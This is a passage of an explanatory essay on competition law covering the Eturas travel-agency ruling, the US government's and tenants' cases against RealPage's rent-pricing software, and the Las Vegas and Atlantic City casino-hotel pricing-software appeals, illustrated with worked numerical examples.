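An agency that had read the message could still escape liability by reporting the practice to the authorities, as 700LT did, or by publicly distancing itself from the plan. Distancing would normally mean telling the other participants, but the agencies could not know who else had received the message. The court therefore allowed judges to accept a clear and express objection sent to the system's administrator.

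Evidence that the agency had systematically given discounts above 3% could also rebut the presumed link between the message and its conduct on the market. An occasional loyalty discount for an old client would probably not be enough, because the agency would still be following the cap for everyone else. Since there had been no cartel meeting, the court also allowed other kinds of evidence.

Take three agencies, each of which gave 5% off before the cap. A customer of any of them paid €950 for a €1,000 holiday.

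The first agency opens the message that afternoon, says nothing and lets its discount fall to 3%. Its customers now pay €970. If the authority can prove that the agency opened the message, a court may presume that the agency took part in the collusion, and the agency has no evidence to rebut that presumption. It could have protected itself by emailing Eturas to reject the cap.

A second agency never opens the message. The system cuts its discount too, so its customers also pay €970. With no other evidence against it, this agency is not liable. But if it changed the banner on its website from 5% to 3% the same day, an investigator could argue that somebody there must have read the message. The agency might reply that an employee had noticed the new rate in the system, and the judge would have to decide whether to believe that.

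A third agency opens the message but takes the extra technical steps on every booking, so its customers still pay €950. The authority has an initial case against the agency because it knew about the plan and did not object. The agency can rebut that case with its consistent 5% discount, because the message evidently did not change what it charged.

An agency that read the message about the discount cap and did not object is liable, while one that never read it is not, even though both charged the same price. A firm that clearly objected to Eturas but left its discount at 3% might also be cleared, although its customers gained nothing from the objection.

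### The final ruling in Lithuania

The Supreme Administrative Court of Lithuania applied this test on 2 May 2016, examining the evidence agency by agency (*SACL has rendered a decision in the travel agencies' case*, 2016). The judges asked whether each agency had admitted knowing about the cap while it was in force. If it had not, they looked for other signs of knowledge, such as a discount that the agency itself had reduced after learning of the cap. If an agency did know, they checked whether it had withdrawn from the scheme, for instance by systematically giving additional discounts.

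Agencies that knew of the cap and did not oppose it remained liable. The court cancelled the fines of agencies that had opposed the cap, or whose knowledge of it the Lithuanian Competition Council had failed to prove. The Council announced that the court had upheld its decision against 29 agencies but had dropped the charges against several of them for lack of evidence.

TopTravel was among the agencies cleared, and avoided a fine of about €40,000. Its director had objected to the limit on discounts and ended the contract with Eturas, according to its lawyers, Sulija Partners (2016). The judges accepted this as distancing. TopTravel did more than the Court of Justice had required, since a clear objection to the administrator might have been enough even if the agency had kept using the system.

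Eturas also lost, although it sold software services, not holidays. The court held that it had arranged and introduced the cap. The Lithuanian Competition Council's annual report, *2016 Konkurencijos tarybos veiklos ataskaita* (2017), explains that Eturas coordinated with the agencies to restrict competition in their market. The decision was in line with a 2015 EU ruling against a consultancy that had helped to run cartels.

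The Supreme Administrative Court was also stricter about fines than the lower court. It found no mitigating circumstances and changed the reduced fines of some of the agencies that remained liable. The agencies' passivity had led to a 40% reduction in 2013, but in the final ruling the court treated it simply as the way they had taken part.

The Council claimed in its annual report that the cartel had been broken up once the case was over, and that customers could now get discounts each agency set independently. But the Council had found in its own decision that the infringement ended in March 2010, more than six years before the final ruling.

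The Court of Justice's test referred to knowledge of the message, whereas the Lithuanian judges' test, at least in their summary, referred to knowledge of the restriction. This difference matters because an agency could discover that its own discounts stopped at 3% without learning that its competitors' did too. It probably mattered little in this case, because the agencies could look at each other's websites. It would matter much more on a system whose users cannot see what it does for their competitors, because a firm there might know all about its own settings and nothing about a common plan.

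### Too harsh, or too easy to avoid

A&L Goodbody's *Competition Law in the Online Environment* warns that, under this ruling, users of booking platforms can be in breach "without taking any active steps to collude". The comparison with a cartel meeting is also open to attack, because people choose to attend a meeting and can see who else is in the room. The agencies rented a booking system for ordinary reasons, and the supplier changed it at less than two hours' notice. An agency that sold two holidays a year through the system might well have read the message, thought it unimportant and forgotten it, so its silence would be weak evidence of what it intended.

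This objection is weaker than it looks for the agencies that read the message. Eturas had written that the purpose was to protect commissions, so they could see without a lawyer that the plan was to compete less. An agency that depended on the system could have opposed the cap in a single email and kept using the system.

Others may find the test too lenient. Probst (2017), in *Proving Concertation in the Context of Online Platforms*, described the standards for platform users as "somewhat lighter" than those for members of straightforward cartels. A firm is safest if it never opens its messages. This is a perverse incentive, and the Council had argued for a duty of care for much the same reason. Lawrance and Linsner (2017), in *Eturas*, advised companies against deliberate ignorance, since it was not guaranteed to protect them. But the court did not say when wilful ignorance would count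 as knowledge. Lawrance and Linsner also found it unclear what evidence would trigger the presumption of knowledge in future cases. Some of the agencies had admitted that they knew, but future defendants will have read the judgment and may be less willing to do so.

The more serious weakness is that the case depended so much on Eturas having explained the cap in writing. If Eturas had changed the maximum discount in the system without the vote or the message, customers would have paid just as much. But under paragraph 45, the cap alone would not have been enough to hold any of the 30 agencies liable. Eturas itself might have escaped liability too, because a concerted practice needs at least two firms that knowingly cooperate. The Council would have needed other proof that the agencies had gone along with the plan, and the informant might have had little evidence to offer beyond a screenshot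 showing the 3% cap.

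## RealPage: rent recommendations built on landlords' shared data

RealPage, a software company in Richardson, Texas, sells landlords programs that recommend daily rents for their apartments. Like Eturas, it dealt separately with competing firms that all used its system. Eturas only capped a discount, whereas RealPage collected each landlord's private leasing records and used them to advise that landlord's competitors. The fullest account of how this worked is the government's civil complaint, which appears with a later settlement in the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). The complaint quotes many internal documents and some sworn testimony, but the government's claims against RealPage never went to trial and remain allegations.

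### What the landlords sent

The suit was mainly about two programs, YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM). Landlords used one or the other for about three million apartments. Users of a third program, Lease Rent Options (LRO), instead typed in competitors' rents themselves, which they got from public websites or by asking the competitors. RealPage estimated that it had at least 80% of the market for this kind of software.

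YieldStar and AIRM collected data from each client every night. The data covered the rent each tenant paid after discounts, the length and status of the lease, the apartment's layout and amenities, and how many people had visited the building or applied for a lease. The public can look up asking rents on listings websites, but not the discount a tenant negotiated, the rent offered on a renewal, or the number of leases in the building next door that end in June. Facts like these, which a firm would not normally let its rivals see, are called nonpublic competitor data.

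RealPage had records from many landlords who did not buy its pricing programs. Clients of its property management and benchmarking products had also agreed to let the pricing software use their data, which gave RealPage access to records on more than 16 million apartments. Its staff made over 50,000 phone calls a month to ask landlords about occupancy, rents and discounts.

Three or four times a year, RealPage used the pooled records to train AIRM's models of supply and demand, and it applied the results to AIRM clients across the country. Every night, both programs also used recent pooled records from competing buildings to work out each client's rents.

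### One apartment, one morning

An example makes the daily routine easier to follow. The steps come from the complaint, but the figures are only an illustration.

A building in Durham, North Carolina, has forty one-bedroom apartments with the same floor plan, and yesterday's rent for each was $1,500. AIRM has already picked a group of nearby peer buildings with similar apartments and rents. It calculates a market range from those buildings' signed leases, today $1,450 to $1,700.

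Overnight, AIRM forecasts that the building needs six new leases to reach its target occupancy but is on course for four. It then estimates that a rent of $1,500 would bring four leases, $1,450 would bring five and $1,400 would bring six. Six leases at $1,400 would earn $8,400 a month, compared with $7,250 from five at $1,450. A landlord deciding alone would probably cut the rent to $1,400.

AIRM cannot recommend $1,400 because that is below the bottom of the market range. It can recommend rents above the top of the range. When no rent above the minimum would produce enough leases, a feature called revenue protection lowers the target number of leases. Here the target falls to five, and the best rent for five leases is $1,450. One apartment stays empty, and the landlord takes in $1,150 a month less than it would at $1,400.

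Another rule, the governor, may prevent even this smaller cut. Suppose demand looked a little stronger yesterday, and AIRM forecast five leases at $1,500, or $7,500 a month. Today's best rent would bring in less than that, so the governor recommends the recent average rent instead, which is about $1,500. If today's best rent had been expected to bring in more than yesterday's, the governor would have left it unchanged.

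In the morning the property manager sees the recommendation and enters a rent for the floor plan, in this example $1,500. AIRM then prices each apartment. For a vacant one on the third floor, it adds $30 for the view and subtracts $20 because the apartment has stood empty, bringing the rent to $1,510. A twelve-month lease would end when many other apartments are due to come free, so AIRM adds $25 and quotes $1,535. A tenant who signs for eleven months avoids the extra $25. This adjustment can raise a rent but never lower it. RealPage strongly recommended a setting that also counted competitors' expiring leases. With that setting on, competitors' data influenced the quote even if the manager had rejected the recommended rent.

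AIRM put fewer limits on increases. Once the building reached its target occupancy, AIRM would treat the floor plan as sold out, even if some apartments were still empty, and recommend the highest rent charged by the building's competitors, $1,700 in this example. If the competitors' lowest and highest rents both rose, AIRM would recommend an increase to keep the building's place in the range, even when the building's own supply and demand were in balance.

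A landlord acting alone has little reason to want a floor tied to its competitors' rents. The floor makes more sense if the competitors' software has one too, because the landlord can then keep its rent high and risk losing fewer tenants to them. A US court might therefore see the floor as conduct against the landlord's own interest, which is a plus factor.

RealPage explained it differently. In June 2023 a landlord with too many empty apartments complained that "something in your model is broken". RealPage answered that, by the model's estimate, a plan to "lease fewer units at higher prices" would bring in more revenue. If that was true, a landlord ignoring its rivals would have done the same. It isn't true of the Durham building, where the sixth lease is worth more than the landlord loses by lowering the rent, but real tenants may respond much less to a price cut than the tenants in that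 example.

### The pressure to accept

Managers could refuse a recommendation, but RealPage made refusing harder than accepting. A manager could accept a whole batch at once but had to reject recommendations one at a time, each with a written business reason beyond preferring another rent. The reasons went to a RealPage pricing adviser or, at some landlords, to an employee whom RealPage had trained and certified.

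RealPage asked managers to finish their review by 9:30, and the adviser approved the agreed rents within an hour. If a manager wanted to lower a rent that the model recommended raising, the adviser took the dispute to the manager's superior. The manager in Durham sees the empty apartments every day and might well want to try $1,400. Accepting $1,500 would take one click, but trying $1,400 would require a written argument and possibly a conversation with the regional manager.

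Landlords who used the advisory service agreed to pay their leasing agents in a way that encouraged revenue growth, and to judge the software by revenue instead of occupancy. RealPage also told clients to stop offering concessions, such as a free month's rent. In at least 683 zip codes, the same adviser was responsible for buildings run by different landlords, and RealPage did nothing to assign competing buildings to different advisers.

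A feature called auto-accept could approve routine rent changes without the manager. By default it approved any change of up to 3% in a day and 8% in a week, which on a rent of $1,500 is $45 and $120. Landlords could change these limits or switch the feature off. RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant clients to switch it on with limits of 0%, at which it approved no changes. The adviser then only had to persuade the client to widen the limits. An internal training document described the eventual goal as clients who "accept all recommendations".

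Between January 2017 and June 2023, landlords accepted RealPage's recommendations for 40% to 50% of new leases, by the company's own definition of acceptance, which was a rent within 1% of the recommendation. The government's lawyers preferred wider definitions. Nearly 60% of rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%. The 85% figure is weaker evidence that landlords followed the software, because rents probably seldom change by as much as 5% overnight ($75 on a $1,500 rent). A manager who ignored the software and kept yesterday's rent would often have counted as following it.

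### How it came to light

A news story made RealPage's methods a public issue, whereas the poster and travel-agency investigations each began when a participant reported the scheme. RealPage had never hidden the basic arrangement. It advertised its pooled lease records to prospective clients, and its executives talked openly about the software's effect on rents.

ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, published its investigation in October 2022 and quoted legal experts who thought the arrangement could lead to cartel-like behaviour. It also cited a RealPage promotional video in which an executive asked a colleague, Andrew Bowen, what part the software had played in recent rent increases of up to 14.5%. "I think it's driving it, quite honestly," Bowen answered. ProPublica also reported that ten property managers ran 70% of the apartments in one Seattle neighbourhood, and that all ten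 used RealPage's pricing software.

Tenants began suing within days. By early 2023 they had brought class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). The cases ended up before one federal judge in Nashville. The Justice Department filed a statement of its views there on 15 November 2023, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Rages Against the Machine* (2024), and the District of Columbia brought its own suit the same month. In December the Nashville judge let the tenants' main case continue. He found an agreement among the landlords plausible because each had handed over its data knowing that its competitors did the same, but he chose the rule of reason over the per se rule.

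The Justice Department and eight states filed a civil suit against RealPage in North Carolina on 23 August 2024. In January 2025 they added six landlords as defendants, with more than 1.3 million apartments in total, according to Real Estate News' *DOJ files amended complaint against RealPage* (2025). RISMedia, a property trade publication, reported that a criminal investigation of RealPage had ended in December 2024.

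US antitrust agencies had an earlier chance to look at the software in 2017, when RealPage bought LRO. An internal document later put RealPage's investment in LRO at $300 million, well above the size at which merging companies had to notify the agencies. A follow-up story by the same newsroom in November 2022 relied on an anonymous source, who said that some Justice Department staff had raised concerns about the purchase but that political appointees overruled them. If the source was right, some officials were worried five years before the public was, though perhaps only about RealPage buying a competitor and not about what it did with landlords' data.

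Several people in the industry also saw the problem and did not report it. One potential client told RealPage that he had always liked the product because it used other subscribers' private data, and said, "That's classic price fixing." A manager at Cushman & Wakefield, one of the six landlords, told a property owner that a RealPage benchmarking tool kept competitors anonymous because of "potential pricing collusion". A Minnesota property manager had been reluctant to join discussions among competitors because of price-fixing laws, and another, at Cushman & Wakefield, responded, "That's a new one!"

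Leniency would not have helped much, because the landlords were openly buying a popular product and probably saw nothing to confess. Soon after the story came out, in late 2022, RealPage began telling participants in its user meetings not to discuss prices or pricing strategies, and some landlords banned their staff from calling competitors for information.

### An agreement to share data

The Justice Department's first claim was that the landlords had agreed to share nonpublic data for use in each other's pricing. An agreement to share information can be evidence of price-fixing, but it can also violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act by itself if it harms competition enough to fail the rule of reason. The government therefore did not have to prove for this claim that any two landlords had agreed on a rent.

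There was strong evidence that the landlords had agreed to share data. A director at Greystar, the largest American landlord, testified that she understood that Greystar and its competitors had agreed to pool their data. Clients who used LRO often asked whether RealPage could automatically update their figures for competitors' rents if those competitors also used LRO. In a 2018 training presentation, RealPage answered that this "could be considered price collusion". The government's lawyers pointed out that YieldStar and AIRM did exactly this.

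The complaint also described landlords sharing pricing information directly, without an algorithm. In September 2020 Camden, another of the six landlords, asked Greystar about its rent increases on renewals, and Greystar's director replied with the August figures and the company's plans for the next quarter. Camden asked LivCor, a third landlord, the same question, and then raised its cap on renewal increases to match LivCor's gains.

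RealPage's user meetings brought more competitors together. At one in May 2021, representatives of fifteen landlords spent about fifteen minutes typing their plans for rent increases and discounts into the group chat. A representative of Willow Bridge, also a defendant, asked, "Are we deciding as a group to remove hesitation?" and added a smiley. The chat survived, although RealPage told the government that nobody had recorded the meetings.

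Investigators could have built an ordinary case on these conversations if the software had never existed. The conversations help prove that landlords were cooperating, but they make it harder to tell how the government would have fared with the software alone.

### An agreement to align prices

Each landlord had agreed with RealPage to use the software as designed. In its second claim, the government argued that these contracts had the purpose and effect of aligning the landlords' pricing.

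RealPage often told clients that "a rising tide raises all ships". One of its vice-presidents said there was a "greater good in everybody succeeding" and that landlords who used the software would "likely move in unison versus against each other". An executive at a landlord that used the software told investors in 2021 that it was better to have competitors who used it too, because they "raised rents when they should".

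Part of this argument would apply even if the software never used one landlord's current rents to price another's apartments. AIRM applied what it had learned from its training data to all its clients, so competing landlords would tend to react to a change in demand in similar ways. If a building had too little data of its own, the software used records from a "surrogate" building. Two competitors with similar surrogates would get similar estimates of demand and therefore similar rents. One of the largest landlords used surrogates at over 80% of its properties.

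In its second claim, the government argued that the landlords' separate contracts with RealPage together harmed competition. This argument did not rely on a rim connecting the landlords. In the earlier example of five bakeries with the same consultant, it could reach the bakeries without proof that any of them was counting on the others. But it required the government to prove much more about the market, because it had to show that the landlords using the software had enough power in particular places to hurt renters. The government listed local areas where YieldStar and AIRM were used to price between about 26% and 69% of the apartments.

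Clifford Chance's *DOJ and Eight State Attorneys General File Civil Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2024) considered it unlikely that landlords' separate deals with RealPage, "without more", would prove a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, even if each landlord knew that its competitors had signed up too. The complaint of January 2025 at least partly answered the law firm's objection by naming the landlords as defendants and relying heavily on their conversations. Since the firm wrote, appeals judges have considered a similar question about casino hotels.

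In a third claim, under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the government alleged that RealPage had illegally monopolised the market for rent-setting software. It argued that a company with harmless software could not compete because it lacked the private data that made RealPage's product attractive. RealPage staff had called the data a "moat".

RealPage denied breaking the law. One of its lawyers, Stephen Weissman, said its use of data had led to "lower rents, less vacancies, and more procompetitive effects", according to ProPublica. The low acceptance rates also helped the company's case, since landlords who rejected more than half of the recommendations had not handed over all control of their rents. Greystar said in a statement that it had never engaged in anticompetitive practices, according to RISMedia's *DOJ Amends Complaint in RealPage Lawsuit, Reveals Cooperating Defendant* (2025).

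### What the software did to rents

RealPage advertised that AIRM would help clients beat the market by 2% to 7% a year. One landlord said it had raised rents by more than 25% within eleven months of adopting YieldStar and had brought competing buildings' rents up too. Neither figure measures the software's effect, because rents might have risen without it.

The best-known attempt to separate the two is *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), by the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim. They identified by hand which property managers had adopted pricing software and when, and matched this to data on apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. Rents at buildings with the software rose more in booms, but also fell more in busts, than rents at other buildings in the same market. This fits RealPage's defence better than the government's claim that the software worked against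 rent cuts.

However, a landlord's response to booms and busts doesn't show whether it is competing, so Calder-Wang and Kim built a model of how tenants choose apartments. They tested whether rents were better explained by each landlord maximising its own profit or by landlords with the same software also taking account of each other's profits. The second explanation fitted the data better, and it implied that coordination had added about $25 a month to the rent of an apartment priced with the software.

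In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers published a much higher estimate of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion for all affected renters in 2023. On a rent of $1,500, the lower estimate is an increase of about 1.7% and the higher one about 4.7%.

Both figures depend heavily on their assumptions. The White House economists assumed that landlords with the same software priced together, and calculated how much more they would charge as a result. This probably overstates the effect, given how often landlords rejected the recommendations. But if landlords without the software raised their rents in response, the true cost to renters could be higher. Calder-Wang and Kim tested for coordination, but in a model like theirs, some other advantage of the adopters' buildings, such as better management, can look like coordination. Their data also end just before RealPage launched AIRM in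 2020. The evidence makes some increase in rents more likely than not, but I would not rely much on either figure.

### The settlement with RealPage

RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval on 18 May 2026, although the article's summary called the approval preliminary. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It accepted limits on its data and on most of the features in the Durham example.

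| Feature | Before, according to the complaint | Under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors' private data in daily pricing | Shaped nearly every step | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
| Data for training the models | Included recent leases | At least 12 months old, and no leases still in force |
| Market floor | No recommendation below it | Landlords can allow rents as far below the range as above it |
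| Revenue protection | Lowered the target number of leases | Software may not lower the target |
| Governor | Favoured increases | Same limit in both directions, chosen by the landlord |
| Sold-out mode | Went to competitors' highest rent | Uses only the building's own information |
| Auto-accept | Came with default limits | Each landlord must set its own limits |
| Refusing a recommendation | Required written reasons | RealPage may not discourage or hinder it |

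If the Durham landlord chose suitable settings, the software could now recommend $1,400. The target would still be six leases, and the governor would now treat rent cuts and increases the same way.

The main exception to the data ban is for buildings with less than two years of records. If the owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use data from another owner's building, but only one in a different metropolitan area. It may not use the same data for two competitors in one area. RealPage must also stop surveying landlords for its pricing software, and it may not host discussions of pricing strategy at its user meetings.

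A court-appointed monitor can inspect the software's code, interview employees and report to the government for three years, with a possible 18-month extension. The judgment lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four. If the government decides within the first five years that the settlement has not fixed the problem, it can ask the court for further remedies.

The Justice Department said the settlement would help restore competition for millions of renters, while RealPage said it merely formalised changes that were "already made or planned" and would not disrupt its clients' business. According to the complaint, RealPage had already removed competitors' private data from parts of the software for some clients, which partly supports the company's account. But RealPage could have reversed a voluntary change at any time, and it can now face contempt proceedings if it breaks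 the settlement's rules.

The settlement still allows competing landlords to take recommendations from the same software, and RealPage to train it on their pooled records once these are old enough. The government's lawyers based the terms on the principle that firms should not set prices using insight from competitors' nonpublic data. They left open whether a shared model could align prices unlawfully without such data. The settlement binds only RealPage and sets no precedent for other software companies, although several cities, including San Francisco and Philadelphia, have restricted similar software.

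### The landlords, the tenants and the states

Cortland was the first of the six landlords to settle with the Justice Department, in January 2025. It agreed to cooperate with the government and to stop using competitors' sensitive data to train or run any pricing model. Greystar settled in August without admitting wrongdoing, and Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims* reported a later settlement with Willow Bridge.

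Settlements in the tenants' class actions created a fund of $359,925,000, according to the official claims website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The fund covers people who rented an apartment in a building licensed to use YieldStar, AIRM or LRO between October 2018 and November 2025. The defendants who settled denied all wrongdoing. Strupp reported that the court had approved the settlements by 15 October 2026.

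In 2023 a RealPage salesperson said its pricing software covered about 4.8 million apartments. The fund comes to about $75 per apartment for the whole seven years if it is divided equally among them, before lawyers' fees. That is roughly three months of the overcharge Calder-Wang and Kim estimated, or one month of the White House figure. Any landlords who overcharged by close to either estimate would have kept most of the gain.

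Some government claims remain. The federal judgment preserves the claims of states that have not settled, although MLex described the states in the North Carolina case as parties to the federal settlement. According to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*, a group of states has asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal makes their claims moot. RealPage has a further reason to settle with them. Its release from the federal claims depends on its cooperation with the Justice Department, and its duty to cooperate begins only once it has settled with all the states in the case.

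The Kentucky Attorney General filed a separate complaint in July 2025. The District of Columbia has settled with several landlords, including two that agreed to pay a total of $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*. The judge has cancelled the 29 March 2027 jury trial date in the District's case against RealPage and the remaining landlords, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

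## Casino hotels: two appeals courts on the same pricing software

The RealPage suits have mostly ended in settlements, without an appeals court deciding whether landlords who shared the software broke the law. Similar suits by hotel guests have reached two appeals courts. The guests sued casino hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City that all used pricing software from one company, Cendyn. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas suit. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit, whose territory includes New Jersey, revived the Atlantic City suit.

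Both courts ruled on the guests' allegations alone, before anyone had produced evidence. Nobody has yet proved that these hotels fixed prices, or even how Cendyn's software uses the data it collects.

### What the hotels bought, and why guests grew suspicious

Casino hotels traditionally kept room prices low because people who stay at the hotel are likely to gamble there. Guests in both cities said that Cendyn's software helped change this, and that the hotels began charging more for rooms even though fewer were occupied.

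The main program, GuestRev, receives a hotel's prices and occupancy continuously and recommends room rates at least once a day. A hotel can put it on "autopilot", so that the rates go straight into the booking system. A related program, GroupRev, prices group bookings. Another, RevCaster, collected competitors' public rates for GuestRev to take into account. Rainmaker supplied these programs until Cendyn bought the company in 2019.

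The hotel guests seem to have had no informant, unlike the authorities in the British poster and Eturas cases, and their lawyers relied heavily on what Cendyn had told potential customers. Cendyn claimed in its marketing that hotels accepted 90% of GuestRev's recommendations. In May 2020, a trade publication quoted a Cendyn vice-president encouraging casino hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" on price.

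The lawyers added price comparisons. The Atlantic City guests used New Jersey regulators' figures on each casino hotel's occupancy and average room rate. The Las Vegas guests alleged that rooms on the Strip became more expensive relative to rooms elsewhere in the city after Rainmaker built RevCaster into GuestRev. They also alleged that prices rose faster at hotels with the software than at the Venetian, which used a different program. A comparison with only one hotel is weak evidence, since the Venetian may have differed in many other ways.

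The RealPage litigation probably also gave lawyers the idea for the hotel suits. Tenants filed the first suit over "collusion by algorithm" in October 2022, according to *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners* (Kully and Kadoura, 2026), and the hotel suits followed in 2023.

### The claim that the Las Vegas guests dropped

The Las Vegas guests originally made two claims. One was that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use Cendyn's software and follow its prices, in a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The other did not require an agreement among the hotels. The guests argued that each hotel's licence was a separate agreement with Cendyn, and that the licences together had raised room rates. The government made a similar claim about landlords' separate contracts with RealPage.

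Judge Miranda Du dismissed both claims in 2024. She found an agreement among the hotels implausible because they had adopted the software at different times over ten years, beginning with Caesars in 2004. The guests had not alleged that the hotels exchanged confidential information through the software, and no hotel had to accept its recommendations. RevCaster did not change her conclusion, because antitrust law lets a business consider its competitors' public prices, as Steptoe's *Clarity Starts to Form Regarding Pricing Algorithm Antitrust Cases* explains.

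The guests at first challenged both parts of the decision, but they dropped the hub-and-spoke claim during the appeal, so the Ninth Circuit had to assume that the hotels had not agreed with each other to use the software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Judge Carlos Bea (2025) wrote that competing hotels would "undoubtedly" break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow a third party's recommended prices. He added in a footnote that their freedom to reject a recommendation would not protect them.

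### Why separate licences did not restrain trade

A software licence is an agreement, but it violates Section 1 only if it restrains trade in the market where customers were harmed, here hotel rooms on the Las Vegas Strip. Bea compared Cendyn to a tax adviser, who can affect a hotel's profits without helping to produce hotel rooms. He considered the licences ordinary sales contracts and found that they did not change the hotels' incentive or ability to compete.

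He imagined a research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all start selling a later check-out time, but each would still want to win customers from the others. Similarly, a hotel that buys pricing advice still has an incentive to undercut its competitors when that is profitable. Even if a hotel knew that its competitors used GuestRev, its decision to buy the program would not be an agreement with them.

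As for the hotels' ability to compete, the licences did not fix room rates or stop a hotel from using other software. The guests cited a 1960 case in which car dealers broke the law by using a shared price list, though no dealer had to follow it. Bea answered that those dealers had agreed with each other to use the list as a starting point for their prices, whereas each hotel had only bought a product.

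The judges also rejected the guests' argument that the licences restrained competition when taken together. They reasoned that if no single licence restrained competition, a group of them did not either. Higher prices could be evidence of harm from a restraint but could not prove that a restraint existed. Otherwise, Bea warned, hiring someone to paint the dining room might force a hotel to defend its room rates in court.

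The painter is a poor comparison because GuestRev's purpose was to set room rates. The research firm is a better comparison, but such a firm supplies facts and leaves each hotel to choose a price. A program that recommends prices to several competitors could recommend a high price to each that is profitable only if the others also charge high prices. Bea did not consider this possibility.

In October 2025, the American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that every agreement restrains trade, so the judges should have asked whether the licences harmed competition. The guests had alleged that they did, citing higher prices and emptier hotels. The institute warned that the ruling would exempt shared pricing software from antitrust scrutiny.

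Bea wrote that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information with the others. He also left open whether a firm restrains trade when it gives a third party binding control over its prices.

### The government's position

The US government supported the guests in both cities as a friend of the court, an outsider that offers judges its view of the law. It filed a statement in the Atlantic City case in March 2024 and later filed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2024) in the Las Vegas appeal.

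Its lawyers argued that competitors fix prices if they agree to take their starting prices from a common algorithm, even if each can then charge something else. They also argued that a vendor could invite competitors to act together and that the competitors could accept through their conduct, without replying. EU law treated the travel agencies' silence after the Eturas message in a similar way. Finally, they argued that a contract between one hotel and Cendyn could restrain trade even if it left the hotel some freedom over prices.

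The Ninth Circuit judges agreed that freedom to deviate was no defence to price-fixing among competitors, but the guests had dropped that claim. The judges were not persuaded that the software licences restrained trade. According to Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, the Justice Department has nevertheless maintained under both the Biden and Trump administrations that algorithmic price-fixing can be illegal per se.

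### Why the Atlantic City suit survived

The Atlantic City guests kept their hub-and-spoke claim. A trial judge dismissed it in September 2024, largely following Judge Du, but the Third Circuit judges disagreed on nearly every point.

According to the guests, each hotel sent Cendyn its current private prices and occupancy. The software processed these "along with" the same data from the hotel's competitors and used the combined data to recommend each hotel's rates. The hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations. Only selected staff could override a rate. Cendyn told hotels to do so only in times of "need and extreme circumstances" and scored them on how often they did.

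The hotels adopted the software at various times between 2004 and 2018. The trial judge thought this made a conspiracy less likely, but the appeals judges looked at how the hotels used it from mid-2018, when all of them had it. Software that learns from its clients' data might become useful for collusion only after enough competitors have joined. On this reasoning, the date of each purchase is weak evidence of when a conspiracy began.

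The guests also alleged that pricing changed sharply. After 2017 most of the hotels' average rates began to rise, and by 2019 they were about $15 to $60 higher. Between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them.

These figures are less striking in context. US consumer prices rose by about 14% between 2019 and 2022, which could account for more than half of the later increase. Hard Rock opened in 2018, so if the earlier totals include it, some of the extra revenue came from a new hotel. Hard Rock used the same software, but its prices showed no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose.

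### Would a casino hotel have cut its prices?

Parallel prices were not enough, so the judges turned to plus factors. The hotels had a motive to collude, because they had struggled with debt and weak cash flow since the 2008 recession. The market had few hotels and was hard for new competitors to enter. The judges gave more weight to the allegation that the hotels had acted against their own interests by keeping rates high as their rooms emptied.

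This example uses invented figures and ignores the cost of cleaning rooms. A hotel with 1,000 rooms fills 800 of them at $150 a night and takes in $120,000. At $130 it fills 900 and takes in $117,000, so an ordinary hotel would keep the higher rate. A casino hotel might also earn $60 from gambling for every occupied room. Its total is then $168,000 at the higher rate and $171,000 at the lower one, so it should cut the price.

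The judges concluded that the scheme would work only if each hotel knew that the others would not undercut it, and that they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion. But the example shows another possible explanation. If the other hotels match the cut, this hotel may still fill only 800 rooms, and its total falls to $152,000. A manager who expects the others to match will leave the rate at $150 without an agreement. This is tacit collusion, which is legal.

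The change in pricing is harder for the hotels to explain. They could presumably watch each other's rates before 2018, yet the guests alleged that the hotels had kept prices low for years. Something must have changed, whether an agreement, better software or a new view of what rooms were for. Reports from New Jersey cited by the judges show that casinos brought in 72% of the industry's revenue in 2017 and 55% in 2019, while the share from rooms rose from 11% to 19%. The hotels may have decided separately to make more money from their rooms, but the figures would also fit a cartel that raised room rates.

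The two courts reacted very differently to this change. The Las Vegas guests had also complained that the hotels had shifted from filling rooms to making them more profitable. Bea replied that firms are supposed to maximise profit.

### How the judges found a rim

The remaining plus factor was evidence like that found in a traditional conspiracy. Cendyn had allegedly led discussions with industry executives, including people from the hotels, about avoiding price wars. The hotels knew from industry events and publications that their competitors used the same software. Most importantly, the hotels had allegedly used the software to exchange private data.

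The guests alleged that each hotel knew its recommended rates drew on its competitors' private data, and knew that its competitors understood this too. Each hotel allegedly then followed the recommendations, believing the others would not undercut it. The Third Circuit judges accepted this shared understanding as a plausible rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves.

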